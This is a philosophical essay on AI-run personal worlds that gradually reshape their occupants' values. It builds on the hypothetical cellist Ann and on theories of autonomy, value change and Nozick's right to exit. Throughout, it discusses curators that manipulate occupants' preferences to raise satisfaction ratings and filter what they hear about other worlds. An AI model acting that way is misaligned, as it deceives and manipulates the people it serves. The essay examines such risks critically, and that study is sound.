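In an old fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016) to criticize the kind of utilitarianism that judges an outcome by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox has what Elster calls an adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting their wants to the options they have. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. A utilitarian of this kind would still see no loss in doing so, because the fox doesn't want them.

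Elster also argues that if people's preferences adapted to anything at all, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, and the goal of satisfying people would give no guidance. A very capable curator could come close to making preferences this adaptable. If it could adapt Ann to any world, an instruction to satisfy her would not determine which world to build.

The fable fits only part of Ann's story. She lost interest in practice after good teaching became scarce, which may well be sour grapes. But her love of applause grew because she got plenty of it and enjoyed it.

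People also adapt in ways that nobody would criticize. A runner whose knees give out may deliberately learn to love swimming. Elster calls this character planning, and he doesn't think it threatens autonomy, or self-government. But Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never clearly separates it from what the fox does. For example, the difference can't simply be that the fox adapts unconsciously, because people also become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and that doesn't threaten their autonomy.

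Colburn's own answer is covert influence, which works only while the person can't see it. He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. If they learn of the trick and still want ice cream, the trick no longer explains the desire by itself. They have either found their own reasons for wanting it or come to regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't sincerely call the grapes sour while believing that he says so only because they are out of reach.

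This suggests a test for Ann. Suppose somebody told her that practice seems pointless to her because the curator removed the people who made it worthwhile. If she couldn't keep believing it was pointless once she accepted this explanation, the influence was covert. But after four years she could easily find other reasons to believe it. Applause is pleasant, her concerts make her neighbours happy, and scales are dull. These reasons are honest, though they appeal to her partly because of the life the curator arranged. Colburn offers the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition for autonomy, so passing the test wouldn't prove that the change was hers.

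The philosopher Donald Bruckner replied in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) that Colburn's argument fails to establish that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Bruckner has also defended many adaptive preferences as fully rational, and he uses the person's own appraisal to separate the worthy ones from the unworthy. Ann would appraise hers favourably, so this test leaves the original difficulty unresolved. But refusing to trust such appraisals can also be a mistake. When disabled people say that their lives go well, others sometimes dismiss this as mere adaptation, although disabled people know far more about those lives than their critics do.

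Other philosophers suspect that when an adaptive preference is troubling, the adaptation isn't the reason. Comparing Ann with the runner supports them. Both lost an option and learned to love what was left, but the runner's knees wore out, while Ann lost her teachers because the curator scored better without them. On this view, the problem is what the curator did to Ann's options, and there may be nothing wrong with her preferences.

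### Wanting to want applause

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other creatures in having second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. A smoker who wishes not to crave cigarettes has one. According to Frankfurt, people act of their own free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by.

He compared addicts who have the same craving but regard it differently. The unwilling addict hates the craving and takes the drug against his will, while the willing addict is glad of it. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, the willing addict would do whatever was necessary to regain the craving if it faded. Ann resembles the willing addict, because if she stopped enjoying applause, she would want to enjoy it again.

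The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that on accounts of this kind it doesn't matter where people's higher-order attitudes came from. Suppose that after two years of gradual influence Ann lived for applause but still wished she cared more about practice. By Frankfurt's standard, her love of applause was working against her will. After four years the wish had gone too, and the same standard counts her love of applause as her own. Oddly, by that standard we could object to a curator that stopped halfway and left her divided against herself, but not to one that carried on until she no longer minded.

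Frankfurt later gave more weight to a person's satisfaction with their motives, which he described as an absence of "restlessness or resistance", according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. A curator that kept raising Ann's ratings would produce something close to this. In the 1971 paper, he did allow that a person can feel a lack of freedom when he realizes that the match between his will and his wishes is "not his own doing but only a happy chance" (quoted in Pomona College's course notes). Ann's match is the curator's doing, but she has never thought about it, so she feels no lack of freedom.

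In any case, a person's higher-order desires may not settle which of her desires are her own. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Most people would think her reluctance is more her own than her wish to be obedient. Similarly, Ann might still feel an occasional thrill at a hard passage and be embarrassed by it, even though the thrill could be the part of her that the curator had influenced least.

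### A change with the right history

If identical minds can differ in whether their values are their own, the difference must lie in their pasts. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes such a case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). A university dean wants an easygoing philosophy professor to work as hard as her most driven colleague, so he has brainwashers give her the colleague's values overnight. The two professors now care about the same things and are equally happy to. Mele holds that the brainwashed professor's devotion to work isn't autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mental life.

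Ann's curator bypassed much less, because it worked through her own experiences, which she enjoyed and thought about, and let her choose among the evenings it offered. Mele's test clearly rules out the brain hacking that Yampolskiy already excludes. It is much less clear how the test applies to a curator that leaves a person's judgement alone but controls which experiences she can judge.

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) treats a desire as a person's own only if they did not resist the process that produced it, and would not have resisted it if they had paid attention to it. They must also have been free of anything that prevents reflection, and have reflected without deceiving themselves. Ann would surely have objected on her first day to a plan to make her give up serious music, but she never faced the plan as a whole. In any given week she could have noticed only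 one more concert or a slightly easier sonata, and she might not have resisted that even with full attention. The verdict therefore depends on whether the test is applied to a week's change or to all four years of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Christman and Mele among writers who connect autonomy with the ability to examine one's motives and adjust them in light of one's other beliefs and desires. Indoctrination that removed this ability would leave a person under the control of whoever had indoctrinated them. By this standard, Ann governs herself if she can still take seriously a good argument for returning to hard music, even if she then rejects it, but not if she is so entrenched that she can no longer consider it.

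Stricter accounts require people to reason well from what they believe and also to respond to the reasons they actually have. The second requirement matters in a personal world because, if the curator selects the facts that Ann hears, she may reason well from them and still miss a strong reason to practise, such as a big recent improvement in her technique that nobody mentioned.

### Growing towards a value

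The accounts so far mostly describe a person examining desires they already have. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018), whose theory Ammann (2023) summarizes in *1. Premise one*, is about people who set out to acquire a new value. For instance, a person who wants to appreciate fine cooking can't yet tell what is good about it. They act on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". If they succeed, they have guided themselves to the new value, and Callard considers this process rational.

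Callard's theory explains why Ann's two loves seem to belong to her in different ways. She worked towards serious music before she could fully appreciate it, and this effort shaped what she came to care about. She became someone who lived for applause without trying to, while she was having a good time.

But people also acquire good values without aspiring to them, often through experiences that Paul calls transformative. So aspiration is good evidence that a change is the person's own, but a lack of aspiration is little evidence that it isn't. A clever curator could also create this evidence by prompting the aspiration itself. For example, it might send Ann a charming old performer who hints that craftsmen miss something about music, and then let her pursue the hint by her own efforts.

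### Ammann's two risks

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, brought these ideas together in *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of essays. Her argument has three premises: human values can change, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems increasingly affect how people's values change. It follows that designers risk building systems that cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

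Ammann supports the first premise mainly by pointing out that people can't foresee everything they will meet. Nobody is born with opinions about space travel or reliable contraception. When people meet something truly new, they have to form a view of it, and she argues that they can't always do this by uncovering a view they already held. She distinguishes replacing a value, as when someone gives up meat after coming to care about animals, from adding one and from refining one. For example, people refine their honesty when they extend it from not telling lies to not misleading others in other ways. Ann replaced a value. Fewer people would worry about her if she had kept her love of hard music and added a love of audiences.

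Ammann judges whether a change of values is legitimate by how it happens, not by whether the new value is good. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate even if it makes poor decisions. Her provisional test is how far people determine the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She applies it to three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely. Another joins a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. The third watches whatever a recommendation system supplies and becomes obsessed within weeks. Ammann finds the first change legitimate and the second illegitimate, and thinks the third has features of both.

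Ann is most like the third jazz lover. She could have asked for her teachers back on any day in those four years, so in one sense she could always correct her course. But this freedom has the same weakness as Yampolskiy's undo button, because the change took away her wish to use it.

The test may also be too strict in some cases. One reader of the essays compared certain changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. A person might sensibly agree in advance to a treatment that they couldn't leave halfway. Ammann thought this objection had merit, but she doubted that anyone could know what a person's idealized self would accept, and she would rather lose some good changes than give up the requirement. Her caution seems right for a curator, which would otherwise be judging for itself when its occupant had agreed to a change that couldn't be stopped partway.

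### When a score crowds out the value

Ammann's second risk is easier to overlook, because a person whose growth has stalled may seem well. Her account of how it happens draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's paper *Value Capture*. Value capture happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions. On a European holiday, one of Nguyen's relatives found that her friends would skip the opera and cancel dinners because they hadn't reached the daily goals on their step counters. He guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

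Value collapse may follow. People attend to what they value, so someone with narrow and explicit values pays less attention to everything else. They can then miss the experiences that would have helped their values develop, according to UBC Philosophy's *Colloquia 2020* (2020). A student who cares only about grades may not notice that a lecture without an exam was the most interesting of the year, and so may never start caring about interesting lectures.

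Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect. A person reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realize the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. A system that sorts applications by the firm's existing criteria will reject that candidate more reliably than a person would, and the firm will never learn that its criteria were wrong. She warns that an assistant that picks someone's hobbies by their established tastes could limit that person's life in the same way. But she doesn't think the effect is inevitable, and allows that other technology could help people develop their values.

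A nightly rating could affect Ann in this way even if her curator never tried to change her. She gives a nine to an easy concert and a four to an evening spent working out why one phrase sounds wrong. After enough evenings, she may start to judge them by the ratings she expects to give. In a subtle version of this, which Nguyen calls application capture, people go on describing their values in the old words but judge success by the new measure. Ann might still tell an interviewer that she loves music, and a survey would show no change in her values, even though she now uses "music" to mean a good night's score.

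Her consent wouldn't remove the problem. Nguyen notes that people often buy step counters because they want the extra motivation, and he still sees a drawback. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people improve their values by living with them for a while and noticing how it goes. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he at first tried to climb ever harder routes, which made him miserable. He learned from his misery that the goal didn't suit him, so he began to look for elegant climbs instead, and flourished. A curator that relieved every spell of boredom or dread would deprive its occupant of this kind of information.

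In one respect, though, Nguyen's argument favours personal worlds. He mainly objects that institutions need standardized measures, so people end up with values "off the rack". A curator doesn't need to compare Ann with anyone else and could use a richer measure than a number from one to ten. That would reduce the danger of value capture, but it wouldn't give Ann practice in adjusting her own values, because the curator would adjust them for her.

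### Should deep values change at all?

Another reader objected to the whole series. This reader argued that a person's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, are exactly the ones they don't want altered, so anything that can acceptably change must be a means to those ends. The reader admitted that people are too confused to have a fixed set of terminal values, but thought they should work out what theirs are and then protect them. A curator that accepted this view would try to identify Ann's deepest values and let only her ways of pursuing them change.

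Ammann had considered a similar objection, that every change of values may really be a change in beliefs about how to get something one already values. For example, someone who wants a yellow box because they think it contains chocolates loses interest when they learn it is empty, but their love of chocolate hasn't changed. She replies that one can always suppose a deeper value that stays constant. One could say that a man who comes to love poetry or jazz was seeking pleasure all along. But because such a value is compatible with every possible change, it can't be used to predict any particular one. She adds that people who describe everything they love as a way of getting pleasure become worse at explaining to each other what is good about those things.

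This reply works well against the claim that people already have fixed terminal values, but less well against the claim that they ought to settle on some. Ann's case shows the trouble with the second claim. If the curator decides that her terminal value is enjoyment, nothing important has changed, because concerts are a better way for her to enjoy herself. But if it decides that the value is musical excellence, she has lost what mattered most to her. Both descriptions fit Ann as she was when she arrived, so choosing one decides in advance whether she has lost anything important.

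### The case for leaving Ann alone

Perhaps Ann has lost nothing. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Hard practice made her tense and often unhappy, and she might never have become the musician she hoped to be. She now looks forward to every week. If her reports are accurate, a hedonist will say that the curator made her better off, and that people who feel sorry for her are confusing what they prefer with what is good for her.

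Many people who think that well-being is getting what one wants would agree. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that satisfying even very odd desires, such as a desire to count blades of grass, can make a person's life go better. If that is right, satisfying an ordinary desire, such as a love of applause, can too. On these views, we take Ann's word about her own life, which also shows her a certain respect. To be consistent, someone who discounts her present values because of their history should also examine the history of her earlier ones. If a pushy father gave her the cello at six, her old ambition may have been no more her own than her new contentment is.

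Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, takes the opposite view, that satisfying a preference benefits people only if the preference has no covert explanation. This seems too strict in Ann's case. It would mean that a delightful evening did her no good because of something that happened to her years earlier.

Elster's argument about unlimited adaptation supports a more moderate position, that Ann may be well off even though her curator acted badly. Her satisfaction may be a real benefit, but it can't justify the curator's choice of this life, since she would have been just as satisfied with many others. Hedonists can partly avoid this argument, because they can still rank those lives by how pleasant they would be. But they then have to accept that if a quick operation would make Ann happier than four years of concerts did, the curator should prefer the operation.

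Robert Nozick used the experience machine to try to show that people care about more than how their lives feel. He expected most people to refuse it because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just to have the corresponding experiences. In Dan Weijers's study, *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84 percent of participants refused.

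But people may refuse partly because they dislike upheaval. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When told nothing about their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay. When told that they were prisoners in real life, 87 percent did. Weijers also asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine, and a small majority favoured the machine. These results weaken the evidence against hedonism, but they don't show that hedonism is true, since about half of De Brigard's participants would have given up a pleasant life for an unknown one simply because it was real. The results are also another reason to discount Ann's wish to stay as she is, because people tend to favour whatever life they already have.

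Nozick's less famous transformation machine, which turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, is closer to Ann's situation. He introduced it to answer the suggestion that people refuse the experience machine only because they want a good character as well as good experiences. If that were their only reason, they could use the transformation machine to improve their characters and then plug into the experience machine, and he was sure that they wouldn't. In a footnote, he considered the complaint that using the transformation machine is cheating. He replied that the improved person would still face challenges, and asked whether their new starting point would be any less deserved than one that came from genes and early childhood.

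A curator resembles a slow version of Nozick's transformation machine, except that the machine's user decides whom to become. Ann's ratings shaped who she became, without anyone, including Ann, deciding that she should become that person.

### Families, schools and markets do it too

Nozick's question about childhood suggests a general objection, because nobody chooses their first values. Parents pick a child's religion and musical instrument, schools reward some talents over others, and advertisers have been creating desires for more than a century. Few people conclude from this that their own values are fake, so it may seem unfair to hold a curator to a higher standard than parents, schools or advertisers.

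Nguyen doesn't object to values that come from outside, because people can treat them as starting points and adapt them. A friend taught him to hear what was good in jazz, and he thinks she would have been disappointed if ten years later he had valued it exactly as she did. Whether a change of values is the occupant's own therefore depends partly on how much room the influence leaves them to adapt the new values.

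Some philosophers reject the distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incompatibilists hold that people don't govern themselves if causes beyond their control fully determine their motives. If motives are determined that way, an ordinary upbringing rules out self-government as much as mind control does, and mind control is just the more vivid example. Even if incompatibilists are right, some upbringings are plainly better than others, and the same reasons make some curators better than others.

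| Influence | Purpose | Precision | Rival influences | Chance to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Usually the child's good, mixed with the parents' hopes | High, but parents misjudge, tire and disagree | Friends, teachers, later a partner | Children visit other homes |
| School | Learning, and the school's own results | Low, since a class shares its lessons | Home, other pupils | Timetables and rules are public |
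| Market | Profit | Moderate, and rising with personal data | Competing sellers, critics, thrift | Most advertisements look like advertisements |
| Curator | Whatever its objective rewards | Very high, with daily measurement and correction | Only what it lets in | Little, unless it explains itself |

A curator that truly aimed at Ann's good could have a better purpose than many other influences on her values, such as a firm that sold her cigarettes or the pushy father. But even a well-meaning designer has to specify which changes are good for her, and an error in the specification would influence her as steadily as malice would.

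Precision matters because ordinary influence is unreliable. Parents who want their child to become a doctor often raise a musician instead, and such failures leave children room to become something nobody planned. A curator that measured Ann's response each evening and corrected its approach the next morning would leave her much less room. Precision can also help people, as when a good teacher sees exactly which hint a pupil needs. It is therefore most worrying when the aim is wrong or no other influence competes with it.

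The greatest difference between an upbringing and a personal world is probably that a child meets rival influences. A child hears one thing at home, another at school and a third from friends, and has to decide among them, which is how many people first discover that they can question a value. Most people worry about families that cut their children off from everyone else, even when the parents are loving. By the same standard, a personal world is worrying even when the curator is kind.

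People also notice an influence by comparing lives with and without it. A girl whose family eats in silence may learn at a friend's house that other families talk at dinner, and she can then decide which she prefers. To make that comparison, Ann would need to meet someone who still loved difficult music and had not come from her curator.

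## Is a right to leave enough to keep a plural future plural?

Ann could look for such a person if she were free to leave her world. Suppose she may leave on any day and stay out for good. Then nobody is forcing her to stay with her easy concerts. If every occupant has the same freedom, it may seem that the future will contain as many ways of life as people want to live. Political philosophers argued about this kind of arrangement long before anyone proposed personal worlds, because they wanted to know how people who disagree about what is good could share a country.

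### Why people who disagree might live apart

Value pluralism gives people one reason to accept separate worlds. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* describes it as the view that many values are worth pursuing and that no scale can rank them. Pluralists can still call some lives bad, so they aren't relativists. In *Freedom of Conscience*, Galston (2004) concludes that if no way of life is best for everyone, governments may prevent great evils but may not press their citizens into a single pattern. He uses the term "expressive liberty" for the resulting presumption in favour of letting individuals and groups live by their own ideas of what gives life meaning.

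Someone who believes in one right way to live might accept separate worlds too. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) distinguished imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into their pattern, from missionary utopians, who would only try to persuade everyone, and existential utopians, who just want their pattern to exist for those who choose it. Only the imperialists have to refuse separate worlds. But missionaries would lose a lot by accepting them, since preaching to simulated people converts nobody.

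A world of one's own is a weaker bargain if its occupant's values drift. Suppose a devout man named Isaac accepts such a world so that he can keep his faith without compromise. If he had compromised with his neighbours, he would have had one chapel in a noisy town. Thirty years later he has stopped praying, because feast days got better ratings than fasts and the curator arranged more of them. He and his old neighbours are at peace, which was one aim of the arrangement. But he has lost the faith he moved in to protect, and he might have kept more of it in the town. A pluralist has to object to how Isaac's values changed and can't simply say that his new life is worse, since there may be no scale that ranks feasting against fasting.

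### The freedom to leave in Nozick's framework

Nozick began by asking readers to imagine any world they would like to live in, along with its other inhabitants. Every rational inhabitant of that world can then do the same, and may stay or leave for a world of their own imagining, whose inhabitants may leave in turn. He called a world that all its rational inhabitants may leave an "association", and one that some of them may not leave an "east-berlin".

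He then asked which associations would last. You couldn't make yourself an absolute monarch, because your subjects would all move to a copy of your world that didn't include you. An association is unstable if any group within it would be better off alone. Rival associations would also bid for members, so the freedom to leave improves the terms for people who stay. If Ann's playing is worth 10 to one village, which gives her only 6 in return, another village that values it equally can offer 7, a third can offer 8, and so on until she receives about what she contributes.

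Nozick saw that you could cheat by imagining people who want nothing more than to live in your world as your slaves. They would never leave, whatever other worlds offered, so their treatment would never improve. He therefore excluded any world whose description logically implies that its inhabitants most want to live there. You could get the same result by giving them a past that conditions them to want it, so he also excluded worlds that the imaginer knows will cause that wish. He didn't exclude worlds that cause it without the imaginer's knowledge, because he reasoned that people can't exploit an effect they don't know about.

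That may be true of a person imagining worlds, but a curator that learns from ratings could exploit Ann's growing love of applause without anyone, including its designers, knowing why this worked. To cover such systems, the rule would have to exclude every world that actually produces the wish to stay. Nozick thought that requirement too strong, and it probably is for personal worlds, since any world that suits its occupant will make them want to stay.

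For actual countries, he recommended a framework of many communities that people may join, leave and reshape. A central authority would stop communities from invading one another and enforce the right to leave. He expected several difficulties: we can't create the neighbours we would like, communities get in each other's way, moving is expensive, and some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Personal worlds could supply the neighbours, keep communities apart and make moving cheap. But they would also make it much easier to keep people ignorant, because the curator controls what the occupant hears about everywhere else.

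### Is a self-adjusting world a design or a filter?

Nozick supported his framework by comparing two ways of finding a good society. With a design device, somebody thinks out one plan and everyone follows it. A filter device starts with many candidates and eliminates the failures. Filtering suits people who know too little to describe what they want, as long as they can recognize some things they don't want. In the framework, people filter communities by leaving or altering the ones they dislike. As communities improve, people get better ideas for new ones and become less willing to put up with bad ones. They can also retry an idea that failed earlier if conditions have changed. Nozick added that simulating an idea on a computer wouldn't be enough, because people had to try living by it.

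A personal world works like a filter in its details. Ann's curator tries hundreds of evenings and keeps the ones she likes. But the evenings also change how she judges them, as her four years of concerts showed. Nozick expected a good filter to become more selective as the candidates improved. Ann's filter could become less selective while her rising ratings made it seem to be working.

Nozick's filter also depends on some communities failing. When people abandon a commune, outsiders can see that it failed. A personal world has only one member and changes before she is unhappy enough to leave, so other people would have few failures to learn from.

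Someone also has to design the curator. If a million worlds use the same one, its design determines how it measures satisfaction and which changes it follows in all of them, and the occupants are only filtering details within that design. Letting people choose among curators with different designs would be closer to Nozick's idea, but anyone who wanted to switch would be choosing with tastes that their first curator had helped to form.

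### How a right becomes idle

To leave, Ann needs an open door, but she also has to know of somewhere else, be able to live there, and want to go. A locked door would violate her right to leave, and so, arguably, would lies about the outside. If she gradually stops wanting to go, nobody has violated that right, but she is just as unlikely to leave.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. In one group of worlds, a tenth of the remaining occupants leave each year, so 96 percent have left after 30 years. In another group, a tenth leave in the first year, but the rate then halves every year, starting with a fall to 5 percent in the second. Only about 19 percent of these occupants ever leave, nearly all of them in the first five years. Occupants of both groups are equally free to leave. An inspector couldn't tell from the second group's low departure rate whether the worlds were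 excellent or the occupants had stopped comparing them with anything else.

The right to leave still protects people from a lot. If Ann's world became cruel or dull by her present standards, she could leave, which would give whoever ran it a reason to treat her well. But the right wouldn't protect her from a world that changed her wishes until it satisfied them, because she would no longer want to leave.

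Ann's options outside her world may also shrink. Nozick argued that a choice among poor options is still voluntary if everyone who narrowed the options acted within their rights. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all rank the other sex in the same order. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two can marry only each other or nobody. He held that they still marry voluntarily. By the same reasoning, if Ann's friends have moved into worlds of their own and her old orchestra has dissolved, she stays voluntarily even though she has little to leave for.

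### Consent, reviews and contentment

Ann's initial consent may settle the matter. Before she moved in, somebody could have told her that these worlds change people, shown her how earlier occupants turned out, and let her refuse. Nozick would have respected her choice even without the briefing. He opposed compulsory information programmes and waiting periods for people joining new communities, and he believed that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

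Consent carries weight for someone like Tom's sister, who wanted to take herself less seriously and might choose a world that would help. It carries less for Ann, who agreed to a process without knowing how it would change her. A better forecast would make her consent better informed. But if the curator could tell her on the first day that she would come to live for applause and want to stay, it would be offering the kind of world that Nozick excluded. Unlike his imagined slaves, Ann would have agreed to it, and that might make the world acceptable. But then her agreement would be protecting her, and the right to leave would add little.

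Nozick also conceded that it is easier to tell a newcomer not to join than to tell a long-standing member to leave, because the member has put down roots. He suggested that people could write contracts that would compensate them if their community departed from an agreed structure, and they could use the money to move. But a personal world is meant to depart from its starting structure, and Ann would never make a claim because she likes the changes.

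Under scheduled reviews, occupants would be asked to go outside at fixed times and choose again. The Amish have a similar custom called rumspringa. At 16, young people get a year or more free from the church's rules and can try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock and roll before deciding whether to commit to the church. Mazie (2005) uses this custom to examine the right to leave in *Consenting Adults?* and concludes that such a right is a deeply flawed test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a minority. He argues that people who prioritize toleration underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires, while people who prioritize autonomy underestimate how much intervention providing one would take.

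A first review at five years would come too late for most people. In the second group of worlds above, 5 percent of occupants would want to leave after one year, but only about 0.3 percent after five. Ann might also leave and then go back for reasons that had little to do with her values. After years in which every neighbour suited her, she would find real audiences slow to clap and real friends often busy.

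Ann would also need a life to go to. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* proposes that the right to leave come with "entrance paths" into general society. For Ann, these might include a home, work and people who wanted to play with an out-of-practice cellist. Still, she would learn more from a long stay outside than from another questionnaire, because she would have something to compare her world with.

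The remaining reply is that a contented person isn't trapped. A happily married woman doesn't have to want a divorce for her marriage to be free. Econlib (2010) similarly argues in defence of the Amish that Amish women are as free as other American women. They face intense social pressure and few leave, but the law lets them go, and the article argues that this formal freedom matters morally. It calls keeping them in by threats of violence a terrible crime, but describes their actual situation as objectionable but "far from awful".

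A locked door would be worse, but Nozick didn't think that contentment settled the matter for his imagined slaves, and he needed a special rule to exclude their world. The married woman also has friends, books and memories that her husband didn't supply. Ann could leave if she wanted to, so "trapped" is probably the wrong word for her, but she can't easily find out whether she would choose this life if it hadn't shaped her choice.

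### Three reasons to want people to differ

How much an unused right to leave matters depends on why one wants a plural future. John Stuart Mill gave several reasons in *On Liberty* (1859). One is respect for each person's values. He thought that a reasonably sensible person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't best in itself. Another is that variety is good in itself, since it makes human life richer, and Mill wanted the public to welcome differences even when they were no improvement. A third is that people can learn from "experiments of living", which show in practice what different ways of life are worth. He expected few experiments to improve on custom, but thought life would stagnate without those few.

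| Reason to value plurality | Effect of homogenization | Effect of entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for each person's values | Harmful if the curators caused it, but not if people came to agree by themselves | Harmful, because people can no longer revise their values |
| Variety as a good in itself | Directly destroys it | Preserves the existing variety but prevents new kinds |
| Learning from experiments | Many worlds repeat the same experiment | Experiments continue, but people don't act on the results |

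Someone who cared only about variety could be satisfied with a thousand sealed worlds, each fixed in a different way of life. The research on recommenders suggests that personal worlds are more likely to keep people's tastes different than to make them alike. If so, respect and learning are in more danger than variety.

Mill compared choosing a life to buying a coat, which fits only if it is made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. A personal world is made to measure, while Nozick's framework offers many communities to choose from. Unlike a coat, though, either could change the people who live in it. Mill also thought that people develop their judgement, and even their moral preferences, only by making choices, and Nozick's framework would give them more practice at that.

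John Stuart Mill borrowed from Wilhelm von Humboldt the idea that human development needs both freedom and a variety of situations, and he complained that this variety was disappearing as people came to read, hear and see the same things. Personal worlds could restore variety across the population while reducing how much of it any one person meets.

Isolation between worlds would be bad for learning. Mill observed that people usually notice the faults of their own type, or the chance to combine it with another, when they meet someone different. Yampolskiy hopes that "what happens in your personalized universe stays in your personalized universe", though he also allows for visits that give people new values. He calls the occupants' decisions "a goldmine of valuable data" for improving AI alignment, so without visits, AI systems could learn from every world while the occupants learned nothing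 from one another.

Visitors would find the results hard to interpret, too. If a hundred occupants tried a hundred ways of life and all rated them nine out of ten, a visitor couldn't tell which life to copy, because a curator can get high ratings by changing its occupant. A bad idea in an ordinary community leads to quarrels, debts and departures, but a commune in a personal world might thrive because the curator supplied neighbours who never shirked. Its success would reveal little about communes of real people. Visitors would learn more from worlds shared by several real people, especially if they stayed long enough to get bored and compared notes afterwards.

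### Would private utopias be good ones?

In an online forum exchange between people interested in AI alignment, one participant suggested that a reasonable lower bound for the future was a private utopia for every person, as isolated from the others as that person wished. Another doubted that this would work, because competition for status makes up so much of people's lives, and worried that some people would fill their utopias with simulated enemies to punish or inferiors to lord over. The first participant replied that nobody could simulate an existing person without consent, but conceded that people could create inferiors and that some utopias would be bad. They still thought this much better than AI destroying humanity.

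The disagreement depends partly on whether the created inhabitants count morally. If they were rational, Nozick's rules would allow them to leave, and a tyrant would soon be alone. Yampolskiy imagines them as characters with no inner experience, so they could not suffer from staying.

Another forum discussion was about whether human values would remain recognizable under advanced AI. The original poster argued that an AI that serves whatever people want, and can also change what they want, creates a feedback loop. A majority could approve of every step on reflection, and the steps could still lead to values that people today would completely reject. The poster put the risk at roughly 50 percent. One commenter replied that a well-aligned AI would understand the danger and wouldn't simply defer to people's stated wishes at each moment. Another thought the AI should keep people's ultimate values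 permanently fixed and let only their beliefs about how to pursue them improve. The original poster thought this was also a bad idea, and wanted values to change only when there was a good reason.

The writer would worry less if humanity spread through space and its branches changed in different directions, because some descendants would probably keep whatever we would miss. Personal worlds could provide such branches without space travel, as long as the curators didn't all share the same bias. This would reassure someone who cares about variety more than someone who cares about respect, and Isaac would get little comfort from hearing that a stranger in another world still prayed.

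### People who grow up inside

Nozick thought of utopia as where our grandchildren will live, and wanted them to be similar enough to us that we would all feel part of the same family. A child born in a personal world would have no earlier values that anyone could protect or use to detect drift. A curator that followed the child's first wishes would supply milk and warmth. The child would also never have consented to enter.

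The right to leave would be useless to these children from the start unless somebody told them about the outside. Nozick considered children an especially difficult problem for his framework. He thought society must somehow inform them of the alternatives, but recognized that a strict community might not want its children to know about a sexually freer one a hundred miles away. He also conceded that if all adults contracted out of the framework, it would stop operating until the next generation came of age. In personal worlds, that generation might come of age without hearing that the framework had existed.

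*The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* (2006) proposes that education should have the modest goal of giving students a reasonable ability to leave their communities, without necessarily teaching them to choose all their beliefs rationally. In a personal world, this would mean telling children that their surroundings are simulated, which would rule out Yampolskiy's suggestion of hiding the simulation from occupants. Children would also need practice with people who don't adapt to them, such as a friend who gets bored or a team that picks somebody else. A curator that tried only to satisfy a child would have little reason to provide this practice.

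Respect for existing values gives little guidance about a newborn, who has none yet. Variety and learning are still reasons not to let one curator design raise everyone, even if every child turned out happy. In the forum exchange about private utopias, the participant who proposed them argued that the AI should serve only the people alive at its launch, and that later generations would do well if those people wanted them to. Children born inside would then depend on whether those people cared about them, even though those people might have moved into worlds of their own long before.

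## What safeguards have been proposed, and do they work?

The right to leave does little to protect occupants who no longer want to leave, so other safeguards have to work while people stay inside. Most proposals come from research on recommender systems, and several exist only as mathematics or simulations.

### Holding tastes steady

Dean and Morgenstern suggest judging a recommender by how close a person's taste stays to where it started, instead of by ratings. In their model, repeatedly recommending an item that a person likes shifts their taste to match it. Repeating even the closest item in the catalogue therefore fails this test, unless it matches their original taste exactly. Recommending a random mixture of items can pass, because items on opposite sides of their taste pull it in opposite directions.

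Suppose nothing in Tom's catalogue matches his taste exactly. Westerns lie 30 degrees to one side of it and thrillers 30 degrees to the other, and the curator tosses a coin every evening to choose between them. If Tom's taste wanders towards westerns, each thriller turns it back by more than each western turns it further away. Averaged over the coin toss, one film multiplies the tangent of his deviation by

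(1 + η sin² 30°) / (1 + η cos² 30°)

With η = 0.1, this is 1.025/1.075, or about 0.95, so each film removes nearly 5 percent of the wandering.

With a larger catalogue, the curator serves each item qᵢ with some probability αᵢ. On average, one item then changes a taste p to

p + η[α₁(p·q₁)q₁ + α₂(p·q₂)q₂ + …]

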